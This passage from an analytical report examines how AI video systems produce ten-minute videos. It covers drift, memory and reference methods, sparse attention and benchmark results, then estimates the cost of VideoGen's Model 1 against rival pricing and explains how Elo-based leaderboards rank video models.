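The earlier example used a picture of 1280 by 720 pixels, with each token covering 16 by 16 pixels over four frames. At 24 frames per second instead of 16, each second of video has six compressed frames, each with 80 × 45 = 3,600 tokens. These figures are only an illustration, because VideoGen hasn't published the actual ones for Model 1.

| | Ten seconds | Ten minutes | Ratio |
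|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 216,000 | 12.96 million | 60 |
| Token pairs under full attention | 47 billion | 168 trillion | 3,600 |

Generating a ten-minute video as sixty separate ten-second clips would take only 60 times as much computing as generating one clip. But no clip could influence another, so the character Dana might have a different face in each.

*Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search* (2026) reports that the open model HunyuanVideo needs about 38 minutes on one Nvidia A800 chip to generate 125 frames at 720p, or about five seconds of video. Attention takes up roughly 80% of that time. If attention time grows with the number of pairs of tokens and everything else with the number of tokens, the same chip would need about nine months to generate ten minutes of video in a single pass, even if it had enough memory. Generating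 sixty separate ten-second clips would take about five days. Newer models and chips are much faster, but a single pass would still take far longer than separate clips.

### One long shot or many short ones

People use "long video" for two problems that need different solutions. The first is making one continuous shot, such as a camera following Dana around the house for ten minutes without a cut. Every moment has to flow smoothly from the one before, and the main danger is drift, the build-up of errors as a model continues from its own output.

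Alternatively, the video might have 100 short shots. The picture can change completely at each cut, and no single shot lasts long enough to drift very far. But Dana's face, the layout of the kitchen and the facts of the story have to stay consistent across the cuts, even if she has been off screen for three minutes.

The methods also fail in different ways. *Memento* (2026) compares StoryMem, which reuses frames from earlier shots, with HoloCine, which generates several shots together. StoryMem's characters changed gradually as the video went on. HoloCine's stayed fairly consistent within a scene but changed a lot when the scene changed. Systems can also make cruder errors at cuts. In a dialogue scene in *PersonaShot* (2026), one system replaced a character with a vase.

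The main difficulty in a ten-minute multi-shot video is keeping it consistent across cuts. The video can still drift if the software starts each shot from the end of the previous one, because errors can then build up across all 100 shots.

### Extension and drift

To extend a video, the software gives the model the last few frames and a prompt for what happens next. It leaves those frames free of noise, adds pure noise for the new frames, and has the model remove the noise from the new frames only. This produces a few more seconds of video, and the last of these frames become the input for the next round. *SkyReels-V4* marks each frame with a 1 if the model should keep it and a 0 if the model should generate it. The same scheme covers related tasks, such as animating a still picture by marking only the first frame with a 1.

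Drift occurs because a video model usually trains with earlier frames from real videos, but in use it has to continue from frames it generated itself, and it builds on any small flaws in them. Errors that viewers would barely notice in a short video can compound until they ruin the picture, as *Rollout-Marginal Distillation for Long-Horizon Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) explains.

In March 2026, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Helios*, described three forms of drift and presented a model with a remedy for each.

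Some drift comes from the way models number frames. A model trained only on short clips has never processed a frame numbered 1,400, and its output can get worse when it reaches one. Helios numbers frames only within its current window, so the numbers stay in the range it trained on. This also makes the video less likely to jump back to its opening scene.

Colors can shift as well. In the drifting videos the team measured, saturation and brightness stayed normal for a while, then changed sharply and never settled again. The opening rarely has this problem, so Helios keeps the first frame in its input throughout.

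Blur and noise can get worse with each round of generation. To prevent this, the team changed the exposure of earlier frames, added noise to them or lowered their resolution during training, so that the model learned to continue well from flawed frames.

Training on damaged frames seems to have helped most, since severe drift appeared within 240 frames without it. Removing the fixed first frame made the picture noticeably worse by frame 720. The longest tests ran to 1,440 frames, about a minute, although the team had trained the model only on clips shorter than ten seconds.

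Helios is also fast, at 19.5 frames per second on a single Nvidia H100 chip, though its frames have only about a quarter as many pixels as 720p. It is fast partly because it works from only 20 compressed frames, or about three seconds of video, and compresses the older ones more heavily. Each new stretch therefore takes the same amount of computation however long the video gets. But if Dana is off screen for 20 seconds and wasn't in the first frame, the model has no picture of her to work from when she comes back.

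LongCat-Video, a 13.6-billion-parameter model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, learned to continue videos during its main training instead of in a later adaptation. According to *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025), the team also added a different amount of noise to each earlier frame, for much the same reason that the Helios team damaged its earlier frames. The team reports that the model makes videos several minutes long without color drift or loss of quality.

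Researchers are still improving how models pass on the history. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) gives each new chunk the intermediate predictions from earlier chunks as well as the finished frames. On 30-second videos, six times as long as those in training, the measured picture quality differed by 1.38 points between the first and last segments, compared with 2.21 and 4.36 for two older methods. Another method stayed stable in the same comparison, but its videos had almost no motion.

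Another remedy is to generate some later frames early, so that errors can't travel the whole length of the video. *Recast the Past* (2026) lists this kind of planning alongside noisy histories and training on flawed output. With multi-shot video, designers can avoid the chain altogether.

### Reference images for separate clips

The software can generate each shot separately and give the model the same reference pictures every time. For shot 57, it would send the prompt with a picture of Dana and one of the house. An encoder turns the pictures into tokens, which the model's attention can use as it removes noise from the new clip. *SkyReels-V4* gives the reference pictures negative positions in time, before the first frame, which helps the model use them as sources and not as part of the video.

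Errors don't build up, because every clip starts from the original pictures. The clips can also run at the same time on different chips.

However, the pictures don't help with details they don't show. If the firm supplies only a front photo of Dana, the model has to invent the back of her jacket in each clip, and it may add a company logo in one clip and omit it in the next. A picture can also be out of date. After Dana stains her cuff, a reference image that shows the cuff clean is wrong.

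*FilmWorld* (2026) deals with this by storing a separate picture for each combination of identity, age and costume, and reusing that picture when the character returns in the same state. Dana with a stained cuff could have her own picture. *EvoState* (2026) includes a good test for such systems, in which a character changes clothes partway through an eight-shot story and later changes back.

### Keyframes made first

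A keyframe is a still picture that sets how the video should look at a particular moment. Co-Director's opening frames are keyframes, and so are the first and last frames that A²RD makes for some clips. The video model that fills in the motion can still introduce errors, such as distorting Dana's face when she turns around.

Opposite camera angles are also difficult, because the second picture shows a part of the room that wasn't in the first. *ViMax* generates a transition video between camera positions and uses it to keep the layout consistent. In its example of a five-shot police interview, the seating, objects on the table and fixtures on the wall match when the camera switches sides.

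Sometimes the keyframe has to show something that no earlier picture does. If Sam drops a wrench into a toolbox and closes the lid, the last frame shows only a closed toolbox. A model that continues from that frame has no information about the wrench, so it may leave the wrench out when Dana opens the toolbox. *Do Video Generators Track the World Across Segments?* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called StateAgent for such cases. A language model that can process video lists the people and objects and their current states. It updates the list for the next prompt, and an image editor uses the updated list to make the final frame of the next clip. A video model then generates the motion.

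On 200 tests with hidden or changed objects, this raised the score from 45.2 to 69.3 out of 100. That is a large gain, but the system still makes many mistakes about things a viewer would easily remember.

### Several shots in one pass

Models like HoloCine take a prompt for each shot and return one clip with the cuts already in it. *Multi-Grid Post-Training for Long-Form Multi-Shot Video Generation* (2026) does this by generating a single video divided into a grid, with a short piece of the story playing in each cell, and then joining the pieces in order.

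This works well until the story runs longer than one pass. *CaT-Movie* tested two such systems, HoloCine and MultiShotMaster, on stories in which characters leave and return. When both appearances fell in the same pass, 62–83% of the characters still looked like the same person. When they fell in different passes, about 30% did. The drop occurred even with gaps of only three to ten seconds, so the cause was the boundary between passes rather than the elapsed time.

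If a model could generate 30 seconds in each pass, a ten-minute video would have 19 boundaries between passes. The model would need some way to keep a character's appearance consistent across them.

### Memory of earlier shots

A²RD keeps a memory of its earlier clips. Many other systems similarly store selected frames, or compressed tokens that represent them, and add the most useful ones to the model's input for each new shot. Unlike a fixed set of reference images, a memory can include details the model generated in earlier shots, such as the view from a kitchen window.

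Consistency depends heavily on the choice of reference frames. *UnityShots* (2026) always keeps the opening shot as a reference for identity and the latest shot for motion and lighting. *GroundShot* (2026) generates shots out of story order, as film crews do. It can start with a shot that shows a character clearly, then use it as a reference for shots that come earlier in the story.

*CaT-Movie* compares these methods on test stories that have 6 to 12 shots and last at most a minute. A language model that can view video checked whether returning characters looked the same, and a match counted only if the video also made the planned change of place, camera or cast.

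| Method | System | Characters still the same | Planned changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clips from text alone | Wan2.2 | 22.7% | 99.6% |
| Keyframes first | StoryDiffusion | 30.0% | 82.5% |
| Several shots per pass | HoloCine | 51.7% | 96.7% |
| Memory | StoryMem | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Memory guided by a shot plan | *CaT-Movie* | 65.1% | 97.4% |

StoryMem kept characters consistent partly by repeating the old framing in 114 of the 674 places where the plan called for a new setup. A face is easier to keep the same when the framing doesn't change. Without the rule about planned changes, StoryMem would have led every other system in overall consistency by at least 15 points.

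*CaT-Movie* tries to separate a person's identity from the framing of the picture. For each character, it looks up the clearest view since their last planned change of clothes or condition. Each new shot uses only earlier frames that show the people or things in that shot, along with empty views of the place. During training, the earlier frames often showed the same people from a different camera position, so the model couldn't do well by copying the framing. Using the most recent frames instead of this lookup reduced character consistency by 9 points, and using no earlier frames reduced it by 29.

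*CaT-Movie* introduced both the system and the test, and the system's lead over StoryMem on characters is too small to be meaningful. Even the best system lost about a third of the characters who returned within a minute. A ten-minute video leaves many more chances for such errors.

The same tests suggest that words are better for keeping track of changes in the story, and pictures are better for keeping a face the same. When a character picked up a bag or changed coats, the change usually lasted even in clips that Wan2.2 had generated separately, because each prompt stated it again. A sentence such as "the boiler is off the wall" is enough to carry that fact across a cut, but no practical number of sentences will fully describe Dana's face.

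More memory can also make a video worse. In a controlled study, *More Memory, Better Videos?* (2026) found that earlier frames improved recall of people and objects but could bring back characters who had left the story, or conditions that no longer applied. In the plumbing firm's video, an old frame of the utility room could lead the model to put the boiler back on the wall. *StoryEngine* (2026) reduces a related risk by keeping the record of the story separate from the generated frames. If the model puts Dana's toolbox in the wrong place in one shot, the mistake doesn't enter the record used for later shots.

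A model may need only part of an earlier frame, such as a sleeve, so *CineMem* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) groups similar tokens from different frames and retrieves the most relevant groups for each new token. In the paper's analysis, each token used only the most relevant 30% of the history, but together the tokens used nearly all of it. The results so far are for 15-second videos.

Viewers will also notice if Dana's voice changes. *Long-Horizon Audio-Visual Generation for Persistent Stories and Interactive Worlds* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) presents JoyAI-Echo-1.5, which stores one frame from each earlier shot it uses, together with the speech from the entire shot. The team filters out music and background sounds so that the model learns only the voice. As in *CaT-Movie*, the training examples show the same character in different scenes, which discourages copying.

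A separate model can handle memory for a video generator. In *REEL*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter planner to choose reference images and earlier frames, create missing ones and check the results. It works with closed commercial models because it changes only their inputs. On a set of 300 shots, it improved consistency by 15.1% for one generator and 20.7% for another, compared with the same generators without memory. It also worked with Seedance 2.5 and Kling 3.0, which it hadn't used in training. Without retrieval of earlier frames, its story score fell from 45.6 to 35.3 out of 100, the largest drop from removing any part.

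VideoGen could add a memory system like this to a supplier's model or to its own, but it hasn't said whether it has done either.

### Cheaper passes

The methods described so far divide a video into smaller pieces. Designers can also reduce the computation each pass needs, so that a pass can cover more of the story.

Sparse attention reduces computation by skipping most of the token pairs. LongCat-Video divides the tokens into small blocks, each covering part of the picture over a short time, and averages the tokens in each block. It compares the averages to find the blocks most relevant to one another, then computes ordinary attention only between those. The version that refines high-resolution video skips 93.75% of the blocks, and the team reports almost no loss of quality. *SkyReels-V4* uses a similar method to reduce the computation needed for attention to about a third.

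An average can hide a small but important detail. The stain on Dana's cuff might take up only a few tokens in a block that is mostly navy jacket, so the model could skip the block. *MoGA* (2025) avoids averages by training a small network to sort individual tokens into groups. *OneReel* (2026) instead organizes attention around scenes, which helps keep them distinct. Both methods generate multi-scene or multi-shot videos of about a minute.

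A one-minute video is more realistic than a ten-minute one partly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the video's length. If a model computed one-sixteenth of the pairs, a one-minute video would have 2.25 times as many as a ten-second clip with full attention, and a ten-minute video would have 225 times as many.

Developers can also generate the video at low resolution and enlarge it afterward. LongCat-Video first makes a version at 480p and 15 frames per second. It then raises this to 720p and 30 frames per second, adds noise, and uses a specially trained version of the model to remove the noise in five steps. The noise lets the model add new detail but is weak enough to preserve the layout.

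On a single Nvidia H800 chip, generating 93 frames directly at 720p took almost 24 minutes. With the low-resolution start, sparse attention and fewer denoising steps, the system made 189 frames in 142 seconds. Video at 480p and 15 frames per second has 28% as many pixels per second as video at 720p and 24 frames per second, so a single pass with the same number of tokens could cover a stretch of video 3.6 times as long.

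The main model in *SkyReels-V4* produces all the frames at low resolution and a few keyframes at high resolution. A second model uses these keyframes as a guide to enlarge the rest and add frames in between. The system reaches 1080p at 32 frames per second, but only for 15 seconds.

The second model has to add any detail that the low-resolution version lacks, and it may add something different in the next shot. It also can't fix a wrong face, because it is meant to preserve what the low-resolution version shows.

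### What to look for in Model 1's videos

Each method tends to leave its own traces, so a careful viewer could make some guesses about how Model 1 works.

| Clue | Possible cause | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No shot lasts longer than about 15 or 30 seconds | Clips of limited length | A plan with short shots |
| Faces or rooms change at regular intervals | Separate passes | Errors in the plan at scene changes |
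| Colors get stronger or details softer over time | Extension | Changing light in the story, or later editing |
| The same framing returns after a cut | Memory or references that the model copies too closely | A plan that repeats the camera setup |
| Shots begin and end in held poses | Keyframes at both ends | A calm style, or the editor's choice of cuts |
| A clean cuff comes back after the stain | Outdated pictures | A fact missing from the plan |

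A user could design prompts that make these traces easier to find. To test for drift, they could request a continuous two-minute walk through a house. In another prompt, they could introduce a character with an unusual jacket, keep her off screen for three minutes, and then show her again from a different angle. Running each prompt several times would help, because one good or bad result may be luck.

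Even then, the clues would be weak evidence, and a system that works better leaves fewer of them. Cuts hide the joins between clips, so a video made in a single pass can look the same as one made from 20 clips. A company may also combine several methods, for example by using memory to choose reference images and then extending the longer shots.

A viewer also can't tell from the traces whose model generated the pictures. Even if the viewer worked out correctly that a ten-minute video consisted of many short clips with a shared memory, the clips could have come from VideoGen's own model or from a supplier's, such as Alibaba's Wan 2.7, whose clips VideoGen offers.

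## What ten minutes of video costs and what the free credits buy

VideoGen has to pay other companies when it uses their models for clips, while using its own model means paying for computing and recovering what it spent on development. At the launch of Model 1, VideoGen projected costs more than 50% below those of comparable models. In its summary of the announcement, the company doesn't name those models or give a resolution or unit for the comparison.

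It is also unclear whether "costs" means the prices customers pay or VideoGen's own expenses. The announcement is for customers, which suggests prices. But a company sets its own prices and doesn't usually need to project them. A projection fits better with an expense VideoGen can't know in advance, such as its computing bill per video once many people use the model. In that case, customers would save money only if VideoGen passed the savings on.

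VideoGen's earlier price comparisons don't show what ten minutes of video costs, because they used different units. *How to create a generative AI video clip* described the company's $74 monthly plan as over three times more affordable than Google's $250 plan, which compares subscriptions rather than the price per second of video. In April 2026, VideoGen put its average cost at under $1 per video and traditional production at $100 to over $1,000 per minute.

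### Model 1's price in credits

As of 23 November 2026, VideoGen's credit rate card didn't list Model 1 separately. It had one rate for AI video at each quality tier. If Model 1 uses the same rates, ten minutes would cost:

| Tier | Credits per second | Credits for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 6,000 |
| Standard | 20 | 12,000 |
| High | 100 | 60,000 |
| Max | 200 | 120,000 |

VideoGen sells credits in packs of 2,000 to 100,000, so one video at Max would use more than the largest pack. Koenig explains that the purchase screen shows the current dollar price, but he doesn't give it in his help article. A user who can see that screen can work out the price of a second of video:

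price per second = credits per second × price of the pack ÷ credits in the pack

For example, if a pack of 20,000 credits cost $100 (an invented price), ten minutes at Standard would cost $60.

Credits also make customers pay more for longer videos. In April, VideoGen's $74 Business plan included generated clips, subject to fair-use limits that varied with demand. A longer video then cost VideoGen more to generate but didn't raise the customer's bill. By August, VideoGen had a Pro plan with a monthly allowance of credits and the option to buy more.

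### What other companies charge

Google charges $0.07 a second for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash at 720p, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026). At that rate, ten minutes would cost $42. DeepLearning.AI's *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* gives the same rate, $4.20 a minute, for Grok Imagine 1.0, though xAI has since released a newer version. The reseller fal charges $0.40 for five seconds of MiniMax H3 Max at 768p.

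Google's Veo 3.1 shows why it matters whether a price is per video or per second. In *The documentation for Veo 3.1 using table is incostient*, a developer on Google's forum pointed out that one page listed $0.40 per video and another $0.40 per second, which is eight times as much for an eight-second clip. A user of the cheaper Veo 3.1 Lite described the same problem in *Veo 3.1 Lite pricing shows "$0.05 per video"*. Google charged that user $0.40 for eight seconds, or $0.05 per second.

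Among Chinese models, MAGI-2 has a list price of 0.5 yuan a second at 1080p. 爱范儿 put that at about a tenth of the price of Seedance 2.5, which implies roughly 5 yuan a second for Seedance. In May 2026, Vidu's developer price list included a 1080p rate of $0.125 a second, and about half that at off-peak times.

Model 1 would be more than 50% cheaper if it cost less than the price in the last column below. The yuan conversions assume seven yuan to the dollar.

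| Model | Ten minutes | Half that price |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5, 1080p | about $430 | about $215 |
| Veo 3.1 | $240 | $120 |
| Vidu, 1080p | $75 | $37.50 |
| MiniMax H3 Max, 768p | $48 | $24 |
| MAGI-2, 1080p | about $43 | about $21 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 720p | $42 | $21 |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | $42 | $21 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite, 720p | $30 | $15 |

If Model 1 cost $100 for ten minutes, it would be 58% cheaper than Veo 3.1 but more than twice the price of Omni 1.2 Flash. VideoGen's claim could therefore be true even if Model 1 were one of the more expensive options. The company knows how widely prices vary, since in its own ranking of video models it describes Omni Flash as a quarter of the price of the flagship alternatives and Veo 3.1 as the most expensive model per minute.

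VideoGen made its projection in October, before Google announced the $0.07 rate on 5 November. The new rate was 30% lower than the previous model's, which was about $0.10 a second, or $60 for ten minutes. If Model 1 cost $29 for ten minutes, it would have been 52% cheaper than Google's model in October but only 31% cheaper at the new rate.

In September, Google began letting anyone with a Google account generate free 1080p clips in its Vids app (McNeal, 2026, *Google's Omni video generator is now free to try in Vids*). In November, it raised the maximum length to 15 seconds (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Generate longer AI videos with Omni 1.2 Flash in Google Vids*). Forty 15-second clips would fill ten minutes, if Google lets one account make that many, but the user would have to plan the shots and fix any mismatches between them.

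Current prices make a 50% saving believable, at least against the expensive models. They can't confirm it without a price for Model 1.

### From list price to usable video

Users pay list price for every second a model generates, including unusable clips. VideoGen advises trying a few different prompts because results can vary. If each attempt at a shot has a probability p of being good enough, the shot takes 1/p attempts on average. With a one-in-three chance, that means three attempts per shot, and the $42 video costs $126. A system like A²RD, which can generate up to six videos for each clip, could bring the cost to $252.

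Retries cost far more if the user can't replace one shot at a time. Suppose a ten-minute video has 40 clips of 15 seconds, and each has a 90% chance of being usable. If the user can replace bad clips individually, the average cost is $42 ÷ 0.9, or about $47. If the user has to regenerate the whole video, all 40 clips must be usable in the same attempt. The chance of that is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5%, so the user would need about 68 attempts on average and spend over $2,800.

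In practice, most people would accept a few flaws or cut them out, and some prompts are much easier than others. But being able to replace a single shot in a Model 1 video could easily save a customer more than a 50% discount would.

Drafting at low resolution also limits the cost of retries. In its Flow app, Google charges 1 credit for each second added at 360p and 3 credits at 720p. Subscribers can then enlarge a clip of up to ten seconds to 1080p at no extra charge. A 360p draft works well for checking action and camera movement, but it may be too blurry to show whether Dana's cuff has the right stain.

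Planning, pictures and sound can add to the cost. The example below uses VideoGen's Standard rates for a ten-minute video with 100 shots and three attempts at each. It assumes the planning agent uses a million input text tokens and 40,000 output tokens, including its thinking.

| Item | Credits |
|---|---|
| Three attempts at 600 seconds of video | 36,000 |
| 100 opening frames | 500 |
| Planning | 960 |
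| 4K export | 1,200 |
| Total | 38,660 |

The two extra attempts account for 24,000 credits, or 62% of the total. Planning makes up about 2%, so even an expensive plan would save credits overall if it prevented a modest number of failed shots. A user could also avoid the export charge by choosing 1080p, which is free. Model 1's price may already include some of these steps, since VideoGen describes its planning as built in.

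The example doesn't include sound. VideoGen offers developers separate tools for voiceovers, music and sound effects, but the rate card doesn't list them. Koenig mentions that some features are priced per character, which probably applies to voiceovers. Developers also need a paid add-on to use the API commercially.

Sound can cost more than the pictures. Magnific, another video platform, charges 4 credits a second to add audio, 200 credits to extend a video and 400 to add lip-sync to an existing one, according to its help page *AI Video Generator*. Reference images may also cost extra. At fal, the price of a five-second MiniMax clip includes up to four square reference images at 768p, and a fifth adds about two cents. Over the 120 clips in a ten-minute video, that adds about $2.50.

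Someone also has to watch the half hour of footage that three attempts at every shot produce for a ten-minute video, and choosing among the takes usually means watching some of them more than once. VideoGen sells human help with this kind of work. In August, its managed product ads started at $500, and the basic package included one round of review.

Even with retries, generated video costs much less than traditional production, which VideoGen estimates at $100 to over $1,000 a minute. At those rates, a ten-minute film would cost at least $1,000, compared with $126 for three attempts at Omni's price. A plumbing firm that makes one video a year would hardly notice whether the generation cost $126 or $63, but an agency that makes a hundred would save $6,300 at the lower price.

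VideoGen may also have meant the cost per usable video. If Model 1 had the same list price as a rival but got each shot right on the first attempt, while the rival needed three, Model 1 would be 67% cheaper per usable video. VideoGen would need to publish success rates for both models to support such a claim.

### The $1 million credit pool

In the summary of the announcement, VideoGen gives the size of the free credit pool but doesn't say who qualifies, how to apply, how much each person can receive, when applications open and close, or when the credits expire. It also doesn't say whether it wants anything in return, such as permission to use recipients' videos in its advertising.

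VideoGen previously offered $1,000 in free API credits as a "YC Deal" on Y Combinator's site in 2024. Other companies give away credits on different terms. fal gives at least $1,000 in credits to selected filmmakers, creators, studios and agencies, who have to apply and describe their work. Higgsfield, another AI video company, doesn't require an application. Each week, its team reviews projects that creators have published on its platform and awards up to 200,000 credits to those it selects.

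If VideoGen also gave $1,000 to each recipient, its pool would cover 1,000 people. If it split the pool among the 5 million users it claims, each would get $0.20, which buys less than three seconds of video at Omni's price. The pool could therefore help a limited group make long videos or give a larger group a brief trial.

The number of videos it could pay for depends on the price:

| Price of a ten-minute video | Videos from $1 million |
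|---|---|
| $21, half of Omni's price | 47,600 |
| $42, Omni's price | 23,800 |
| $126, Omni's price with three attempts per shot | 7,900 |
| $240, Veo 3.1's price | 4,200 |

VideoGen will probably spend much less than $1 million on the pool. The face value of a credit normally includes a profit margin, and some recipients won't use everything they get. As a rough formula:

cost to VideoGen = face value × share of credits used × cost of supplying $1 of credits

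If recipients used 60% of the $1 million in credits and each dollar's worth cost VideoGen 40 cents to supply, the pool would cost it $240,000. The 60% and 40 cents are invented figures. In March 2025, VideoGen's *Build the future with video* offered startups $30,000 of API credits for $6,000, or 20 cents on the dollar. At that rate, $1 million of credits would sell for $200,000. VideoGen may have accepted a loss to win customers, so we can't tell from this price what the credits cost to supply.

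Using spare computing capacity could reduce the cost further, because running a chip that VideoGen has already paid for adds little expense if the chip would otherwise be idle. This is probably why Vidu offers an off-peak discount and Google Flow has a lower-priority mode that lets some subscribers generate Veo 3.1 Lite clips for no credits. VideoGen could process free requests when paying customers are less active.

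These savings depend on which model recipients use. If they can spend the credits on Veo 3.1 or Seedance through VideoGen's router, VideoGen pays the supplier for every clip. If they have to use Model 1, VideoGen pays only for the computing, and it also gets examples of what people try to make and where the model fails.

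## How Model 1 compares and how long videos are tested

Companies advertise different kinds of length for AI video. A product can offer ten-minute videos even if its model stops at 30 seconds, because clips can be joined, and the total length then depends mainly on how many clips someone will pay for. The table therefore lists single passes, extended sequences and assembled videos separately. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

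| | Single pass | Extended sequence | Assembled video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 30 s | – | – |
| MAGI-2 | 30 s | – | – |
| HiDream V1 | 20 s | – | – |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 15 s | 30 s on Higgsfield | – |
| LongCat-Video | – | Several minutes | – |
| JoyAI-Echo | – | – | 5 min |
| vivago R1 | – | – | 5 min per run |
| Higgsfield | 30 s | – | Over 10 min |
| A²RD, a research system | – | – | 10 min |
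| VideoGen Model 1 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 10 min, if it assembles clips |

MAGI-2 generates clips of 4 to 30 seconds in a single pass, either as one continuous take or as several shots, according to 杨 (2026) in *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布*. Higgsfield's *Creator Hub* says Omni can extend a video by 3 to 10 seconds at a time, up to a total of 30 seconds. Even with extension, Omni therefore only matches the length Seedance 2.5 can generate in one run.

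JoyAI-Echo, an open model from the Chinese retailer JD, is harder to compare with Model 1. 机器之心's *视频AI卷向5分钟* (2026) describes a two-and-a-half-minute cartoon with more than ten shots, made from one request. The model probably made it in several runs, since the later version 1.5 relies on a memory of earlier shots.

It is also unclear whether Model 1 generates ten minutes of video in a single pass or assembles it from clips. If it uses a single pass, its maximum length is twenty times that of the best commercial models in the table, but if it assembles clips, its maximum is roughly the same as Higgsfield's.

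### Higgsfield's ten minutes

Higgsfield raised its maximum video length from one minute to over ten in mid-October 2026, using GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Reports differ on Astra's role. gen-ai.news' *Higgsfield takes AI video from 1 minute to over 10* (2026) calls it the "extended video backbone", which suggests that Astra helps generate the frames. IT之家's *AI长视频时代来临* (2026), a report on OpenAI's announcement, describes creative agents that use Astra to call external tools for tasks such as 3D modeling.

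The second account fits the other evidence much better. In its guide to making games with Astra, Higgsfield assigns coding, reasoning and coordination to Astra and the creative assets to its own system. OpenAI's September piece, *Higgsfield AI ships new video features in a day with GPT-6 Astra*, is about producing variations of ads and developing features faster. Higgsfield also had many generators that an agent could direct. Its Supercomputer 2.0 agent coordinates more than 35 image, audio and video models, according to The Next Web's *Higgsfield launches enterprise marketing agents built on NVIDIA*.

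Model 1's ten-minute videos are almost certainly assembled from shorter clips, and Astra probably directs the work. The clearest evidence is Higgsfield's *AI Long Video Generator*, which in November still limited each generation to 30 seconds. The company says there that the tool doesn't render a several-minute video from one script in one pass. Users generate scenes, extend them where necessary and join them in an editor, or ask Supercomputer to assemble certain kinds of video.

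Higgsfield says Astra keeps characters, scenes and visual details consistent by using tools. A 3D model could well help with this, because software that has a model of a kitchen can show the room from any angle with the sink in the same place. But neither report on the launch includes a measurement of how well this works.

Higgsfield's team has used the process to make educational videos of over ten minutes for its YouTube channel, which has almost 500,000 subscribers. Viewers can judge the finished videos, but they can't see the failed attempts or how much the team fixed by hand.

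Higgsfield was already offering videos of up to ten minutes in July through its Explainer tool, which turns a script into an illustrated 2D video with a single narrator. The old one-minute limit therefore probably applied to other kinds of video. Explainer's task is likely easier, since an off-screen narrator needs no lip-sync and a drawn face has fewer details to get wrong.

### vivago R1 and "unlimited" length

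HiDream presented its agent vivago R1 in July 2026 as the first in the world to make videos of unlimited length. *智象未来上线vivago R1，单次可生成5分钟视频* (于, 2026) reported that when the company opened R1 to users worldwide in September, each run could produce up to five minutes of video, which users could extend through further conversation. "Unlimited" seems to mean that users can keep adding to a video, which almost any editor that joins clips also allows.

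Five minutes is still long for a video made in one run. A main agent divides up the user's idea, and other agents handle the script, storyboard, characters, scenes and sound. Users can save characters and places for later projects. At the launch event, creators showed an almost five-minute film based on *Journey to the West*, with several characters and locations.

HiDream also reported that 85% of R1's output was usable in its internal tests. 于 noted that there was no third-party data to compare this with. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to shots or whole videos.

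Suppose a five-minute video has 50 shots, and each succeeds or fails independently. If 85% of shots are usable, only about 0.03% of videos will have no unusable shots, and a typical video will need several repairs. For 85% of videos to have no unusable shots, each shot must succeed about 99.7% of the time, which would be better than any result in the published tests.

### Whether Model 1 was first

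VideoGen describes Model 1 only as the company's first video generation model. Explainer offered ten-minute AI videos in July, so Model 1 was not the first product to make them. Do and colleagues had also tested A²RD on ten-minute videos by September.

Even if the claim is restricted to realistic multi-shot video, we can't tell whether Model 1 or Higgsfield's new limit came first. Higgsfield's limit dates from 13 or 14 October, depending on the time zone, and VideoGen's summary gives only the month for Model 1.

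Model 1 could still be first in a narrower sense, for example as the first commercial model in which one network plans and generates all ten minutes without joining separate runs. That would be technically impressive, but VideoGen would have to disclose much more about the design before anyone could credit the model with it.

### How video models get their rankings

Quality is harder to compare than length, and most public rankings rely on people's preferences. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, shows viewers two clips made from the same prompt, without naming the models, and asks them to pick the better one. The votes produce an Elo score, a rating that originated in chess.

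In the standard version, if two models have ratings A and B, the predicted chance that viewers prefer the first is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A 100-point lead raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64%, but a 10-point lead raises it to only 51.4%.

After each vote, the winner gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser loses the same number, where K sets how fast ratings move. If K is 16, a model gains 8 points for beating an equal, about 12 for beating a model rated 200 points higher, and about 4 for beating one rated 200 points lower. Many leaderboards instead fit all the votes together, so the order of the votes doesn't matter, but the ratings mean the same thing.

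MAGI-2, for example, had 1163 points and was tied for first place in image-to-video within a day of its November launch, according to Faisal (2026) in *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound*. Its average over four tasks was 1150.3, compared with 998.5 for the smaller August preview. That gap predicts that viewers would choose MAGI-2 over the preview about 71% of the time.

Other outlets reported different positions for MAGI-2. 智东西's *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026) put it first in image-to-video, while 杨 put it second in the world without naming a category. All three reports could be right, because positions near the top can differ with ties, separate categories and new votes.

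Small leads also take many votes to confirm. A tester would need about 4,800 direct votes between the two models to distinguish a 51.4% win rate from an even split with reasonable confidence. Comparisons with other models help, but a one-place difference in a new ranking often means very little.

Leaderboards can also rank the same model differently. HiDream V1 entered Artificial Analysis's ranking for image-to-video with sound in fourth place and Arena.ai's image-to-video ranking in eighth, according to HiDream's press release, *全球AI视频模型第一梯隊再添中國力量*. The sites have different voters and competing models, so both positions could be correct.

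### Why votes on clips say little about ten minutes

Viewers comparing two short clips mostly respond to picture quality, movement, sound and how closely each clip follows the prompt. These also matter in long videos, but short clips can't show whether a character is still recognizable after three minutes off screen, and they rarely have enough story to reveal plot holes.

VideoGen's *Best AI Video Models* includes a typical showpiece, a Seedance 2.0 clip of a parkour runner crossing Moroccan rooftops at dusk, with wide drone shots, close handheld shots and audible footsteps. The prompt is demanding in movement and camerawork, but it doesn't require the runner to reappear later in different clothes or viewers to remember why he was running.

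Collecting the votes would also take far longer. Watching two 15-second clips takes half a minute, so 4,800 votes take 40 hours. With ten-minute videos, the same number would take 1,600 hours, and many volunteers would probably stop watching early. Their votes would then mostly reflect the openings, which usually drift the least.

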